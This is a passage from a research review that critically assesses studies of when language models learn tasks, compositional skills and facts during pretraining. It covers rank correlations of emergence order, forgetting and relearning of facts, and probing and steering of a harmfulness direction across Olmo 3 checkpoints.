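| 80% of the model's best score | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

Agreement is much weaker with relative rules. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can pass a relative threshold early without being any good at the task. A model whose best score is 10%, for example, passes the "half of best" threshold at 5%. The detailed results fit this explanation. Under the "half of best" rule, the three Pythia models still agree fairly well with one another (0.75 to 0.87), while the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the largest OLMo 2 hardly agree (0.09). Evanson and colleagues also used a relative rule, but with models that were all the same size.

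Another possible cause is the treatment of tasks that a model never learns. Liu and colleagues give all of them the same date, just after the end of training. If two models fail the same tasks, those tasks raise the correlation even though neither model learned them in any order. Suppose both models fail the same share $u$ of a large set of tasks and learn the rest in completely unrelated orders. The expected correlation is then

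$$\rho = \frac{3u}{1+u+u^2}.$$

| Share of tasks that neither model learns | Correlation with unrelated orders |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.48 |
| 40% | 0.77 |

So an average of 0.81 could reflect a strongly shared order, or mostly a shared set of hard tasks. Scores on the composites that involve reversing a word usually stayed at zero, and 12 of the 38 composites end with a reversed word. Twelve tasks out of 91 would produce a correlation of only about 0.34, but the smaller models presumably fail many more. For each pair of models, the appendix lists the same number of tasks under every rule, so it seems that none of the rules excludes the failures. (Those numbers run from 93 to 107, which doesn't match a suite of 91.)

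The shared date could also explain part of the difference between the two kinds of rule. Every model reaches 80% of its own best score at some point, so a relative rule leaves few tasks undated. The data and code are public, and recalculating the correlations using only tasks that both models learned would largely show how much the shared date affects them.

The *p*-values (all below $10^{-7}$) don't help here, because shared failures would also produce low *p*-values. They were also calculated as if the tasks were independent, although many are variants of each other. For example, one task is to translate a word into French and capitalise it, and another is to translate the same word and put it in lower case.

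Until someone makes that comparison, the safest reading is that models are similar in which tasks become feasible early and which become feasible late or never. There is less evidence that they are similar in when each task improves relative to its own ceiling.

### Composites and their parts

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a composite task emerges after the simple tasks it combines. It did in 54 of 76 cases (71%). In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in three it emerged before both, all involving the first-letter task discussed earlier. They don't explain the total of 76, which is twice the number of composites in the suite.

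If the dates were random and without ties, a composite would come after both of its parts a third of the time and before both a third of the time. The observed rates were 71% and 4%. But a composite that the model never learns automatically counts as in the right order. If the 12 reversed-word composites account for 24 of the 76 cases, then 30 of the other 52 (58%) were in order.

The pattern could also arise just because composites are harder. Researchers could check this by comparing each composite with simple tasks that it doesn't contain. If "RUNNING" emerged after its own parts about as often as after unrelated tasks of similar difficulty, the order would be weak evidence about how skills combine.

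### Predicting a curve without measuring it

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict a composite's learning curve from the model's hidden states:

1. For each task, average the hidden states at the end of prompts that the model answers correctly. (For the largest OLMo 2, they used the outputs of selected attention heads.)
2. Set one composite aside.
3. Predict its accuracy at every point in training by combining the curves of the other tasks, using weights based on how similar the tasks' averages are.

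The average $R^2$ over 26 composites was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. The curve for translating a French word into English and capitalising it had an $R^2$ of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 percentage points. From English to French, the $R^2$ was only 0.51.

Here $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it does not measure errors in level. A prediction that was always half the real accuracy would score 1. When the method could use only the curves of simple tasks, $R^2$ for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.86, while the average error grew from 10 to 24 percentage points. Across the nine models, the average error grew from about 11 to 24 points. Most of the method's accuracy therefore depends on having the curves of other composite tasks, some of which are close variants of the one being predicted.

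Most learning curves rise, so even an unrelated curve can correlate well with the correct one. The average curve of the other composites, which doesn't use hidden states, would be a useful baseline. The method also needs prompts that the model answers correctly, so it can fill in a curve only after some checkpoint has learned the task. It can't forecast when a model will learn something it can't yet do.

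### Changing the start of training

Models might learn in a shared order because most of them train on similar text. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, August 2026) varied the data that models train on first. The researchers trained four copies of a 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One copy started from random weights. The other three each trained first on roughly 2.6 to 2.8 billion tokens of symbols from formal logic derivations, nested brackets, or simple operations such as sorting.

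They reused the tasks from Liu and colleagues and kept the 17 on which at least one run reached 80%. The model that began with logic finished with an average accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the model trained only on language. It also reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of language. The language-only model must have reached 80% and then declined, since it finished below that level, so the 36 billion figure depends on counting the first time it reached 80%.

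The order of the tasks changed less than the speed:

| Starts compared | Tasks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Language only and logic | 14 | 0.80 |
| Language only and brackets | 14 | 0.80 |
| Language only and sorting | 10 | 0.77 |
| Brackets and sorting | 11 | 0.77 |
| Brackets and logic | 15 | 0.56 |
| Sorting and logic | 13 | 0.90 |

The number of tasks varies, presumably because only tasks with a date in both runs count. If so, shared failures can't have inflated the correlations, which makes these results useful support for the larger study.

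But with so few tasks, the correlations are imprecise. The approximate 95% interval is 0.47 to 0.93 for the first correlation and 0.06 to 0.83 for the lowest. Cheng and colleagues did only one full run per condition, so it isn't clear whether the brackets and logic runs differ more than two runs of the same condition with different seeds would. Some tasks are also tiny, including one with a single question, whose score can only be 0% or 100%.

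The order therefore seems to stay the same when training starts differently. The change of curriculum was mild, though, because all four models then trained on the same language data. Rearranging that data, for instance by putting all the translations first, would be a stronger test.

The effect on grammar is even smaller. All four models reached about 80% on BLiMP within 10 to 25 billion tokens, and their scores stayed close together. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models with and without a similar symbolic start at 12 combinations of model size and data. The differences on BLiMP were smaller than the variation between checkpoints of one run, and in five or six of the 12 comparisons their sign depended on which checkpoints the researchers averaged.

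### Facts learned, lost and relearned

Number agreement is a rule, and a model that has learned it can apply it to new nouns. A set of capital cities is a list of separate facts, and the model can learn some while it forgets others. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) splits the change in accuracy between two models into

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{share newly right} - \text{share newly wrong}.$$

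If a model starts getting 30 of 200 capitals right and starts getting 24 others wrong, its accuracy rises by only 3 percentage points, although 54 answers changed. Researchers need the scores for each question to see these changes.

Gottesman and colleagues made this kind of count for their models trained on Wikipedia. The model learned some facts in the first 20,000 steps and went on learning and forgetting until the end. The share of facts it learned was highest in the last 20,000 steps and didn't follow the learning rate, which was falling by then. There is no later checkpoint, so we can't tell how many of those facts the model would have retained.

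Some of the apparent forgetting in any such count may be noise between checkpoints. Counting a fact as learned or forgotten only after the same result at two checkpoints in a row would remove much of this noise.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* finds that a model's chance of recalling a fact rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of how often the fact appears, so going from 10 to 100 appearances helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. This is consistent with the finding that models also forget frequent facts, because a model has to learn a fact before it can forget it.

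In later training, the loss can be a poor measure of factual knowledge. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes an experiment that further trained a billion-parameter Llama model on documents about particular entities, repeated 100 times. Recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while the loss on the text kept falling before it levelled off. The model repeatedly learned and forgot facts about frequent entities, and it never learned facts about some of the rare ones. Ordinary pretraining rarely repeats text so often, and this experiment trained only a small set of added weights, so the collapse may be much worse than in a normal run.

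New facts can also displace old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained a model on facts about one set of people, then fine-tuned it on facts about others. The model's recall of the first set collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Mixing in some of the old data reduced the forgetting and helped the model recover. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) similarly identifies continued exposure to facts as the main protection against losing them during fine-tuning. The model learned facts faster when it already had some latent knowledge of them, but the paper found no evidence that this knowledge protected facts the model already answered correctly.

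A model that answers a question wrongly may still retain the fact. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) traces the parts of GPT-2 Small that produce factual answers. Training on new facts changed more than 60% of the connections between those parts, but replaying part of the old data restored some of them. The paper explains this by proposing that a model can keep the potential to recall a fact it seems to have forgotten.

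A question library could test whether a model keeps something of a forgotten fact by measuring how quickly the model relearns it. After a model stops naming a country's capital correctly, the researcher could train one copy of the checkpoint on that fact again, and another copy on an equally common fact that the model never knew. If the old fact needs fewer repetitions, the model had kept something of it. Two curves therefore describe a factual concept better than a single acquisition date does. One shows the share of facts the model has ever answered correctly, and the other shows the share it answers correctly now.

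### Harmfulness in Olmo 3

Developers also want to know when a model begins to represent things that matter for safety, such as whether a request is harmful. Maruyama and Pace studied this in 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from its random starting weights to the finished assistant. They posted the work on the forum LessWrong and call it exploratory. LessWrong's automated screening rejected the post under a rule against text written with the help of language models, but that doesn't show whether the experiments are sound. No reviewers have checked the results, so they are best treated as leads for further study.

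For each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, they took 1,000 harmful prompts and a set of ordinary requests. They averaged the hidden states of each group at layer 15 and used the difference between the averages as the direction for that kind of harm. They then used AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well each direction separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones.

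The first results suggested that the model could recognise harm before it had learned anything. AUROC was about 0.9 at the random starting weights. The likely reason is that harmful prompts contain distinctive words, which even an untrained model preserves. Changing the test prompts lowered the early scores:

| Test prompts | AUROC near the start of training |
|---|---|
| From the same datasets | About 0.9 or higher |
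| The same prompts, rewritten in different vocabulary | About 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Harmful prompts from elsewhere, and harmless versions with the same structure | About 0.5 to 0.7 |

With the last set, scores rose fairly steadily during training. When a further rewrite changed the sentence structure of only the harmless prompts, scores from early in training went up again. The curve for "harmfulness" therefore depends heavily on how closely the two groups of prompts match. With an unmatched set, the model would appear to have learned the concept at step 0.

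In the control with random labels, the average AUROC over 20 repetitions stayed at 0.51, as expected, but individual repetitions scored far above or below that at late checkpoints. Running such a control only once could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

The seven directions never merged into one. Their relation to a general direction for harm changed sharply before about step 1,000 and then stayed mostly stable, with privacy the furthest from the rest. But all seven curves moved together, and the average hidden state of harmless prompts moved in much the same way. Most of the changes probably reflect the whole model reorganising, so the curves provide little evidence about the separate concepts.

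Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but much less well after post-training. Those from about step 80,000 onwards worked in both periods. This suggests that post-training reused an existing distinction, although the test used the original prompts, with their distinctive words.

Maruyama and Pace also used the directions to steer the finished assistant, which normally refused about 32% of the test requests. Directions from the earliest checkpoints produced nonsense or had no consistent effect. From about step 100,000, adding the direction for harm made the assistant refuse somewhat more often, and directions from post-training had a much stronger effect. Subtracting a direction reduced refusals only slightly, so refusing must depend on more than this representation of harm.

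The steering study of Crystal tested whether each checkpoint could be steered with its own vector. Here, only the finished assistant was steered, so the results show when a direction began to resemble one the assistant uses. An earlier checkpoint might have represented harm well along a different direction.

Similar problems would arise in finding when deception or a persona trait emerges during training. Lies and honest statements, for instance, often differ in topic and tone, and a linear probe could use those differences to separate them at an early checkpoint. The library's builder would need pairs of texts with the same vocabulary and structure that differ only in the speaker's honesty, and would have to run them on the untrained model first.
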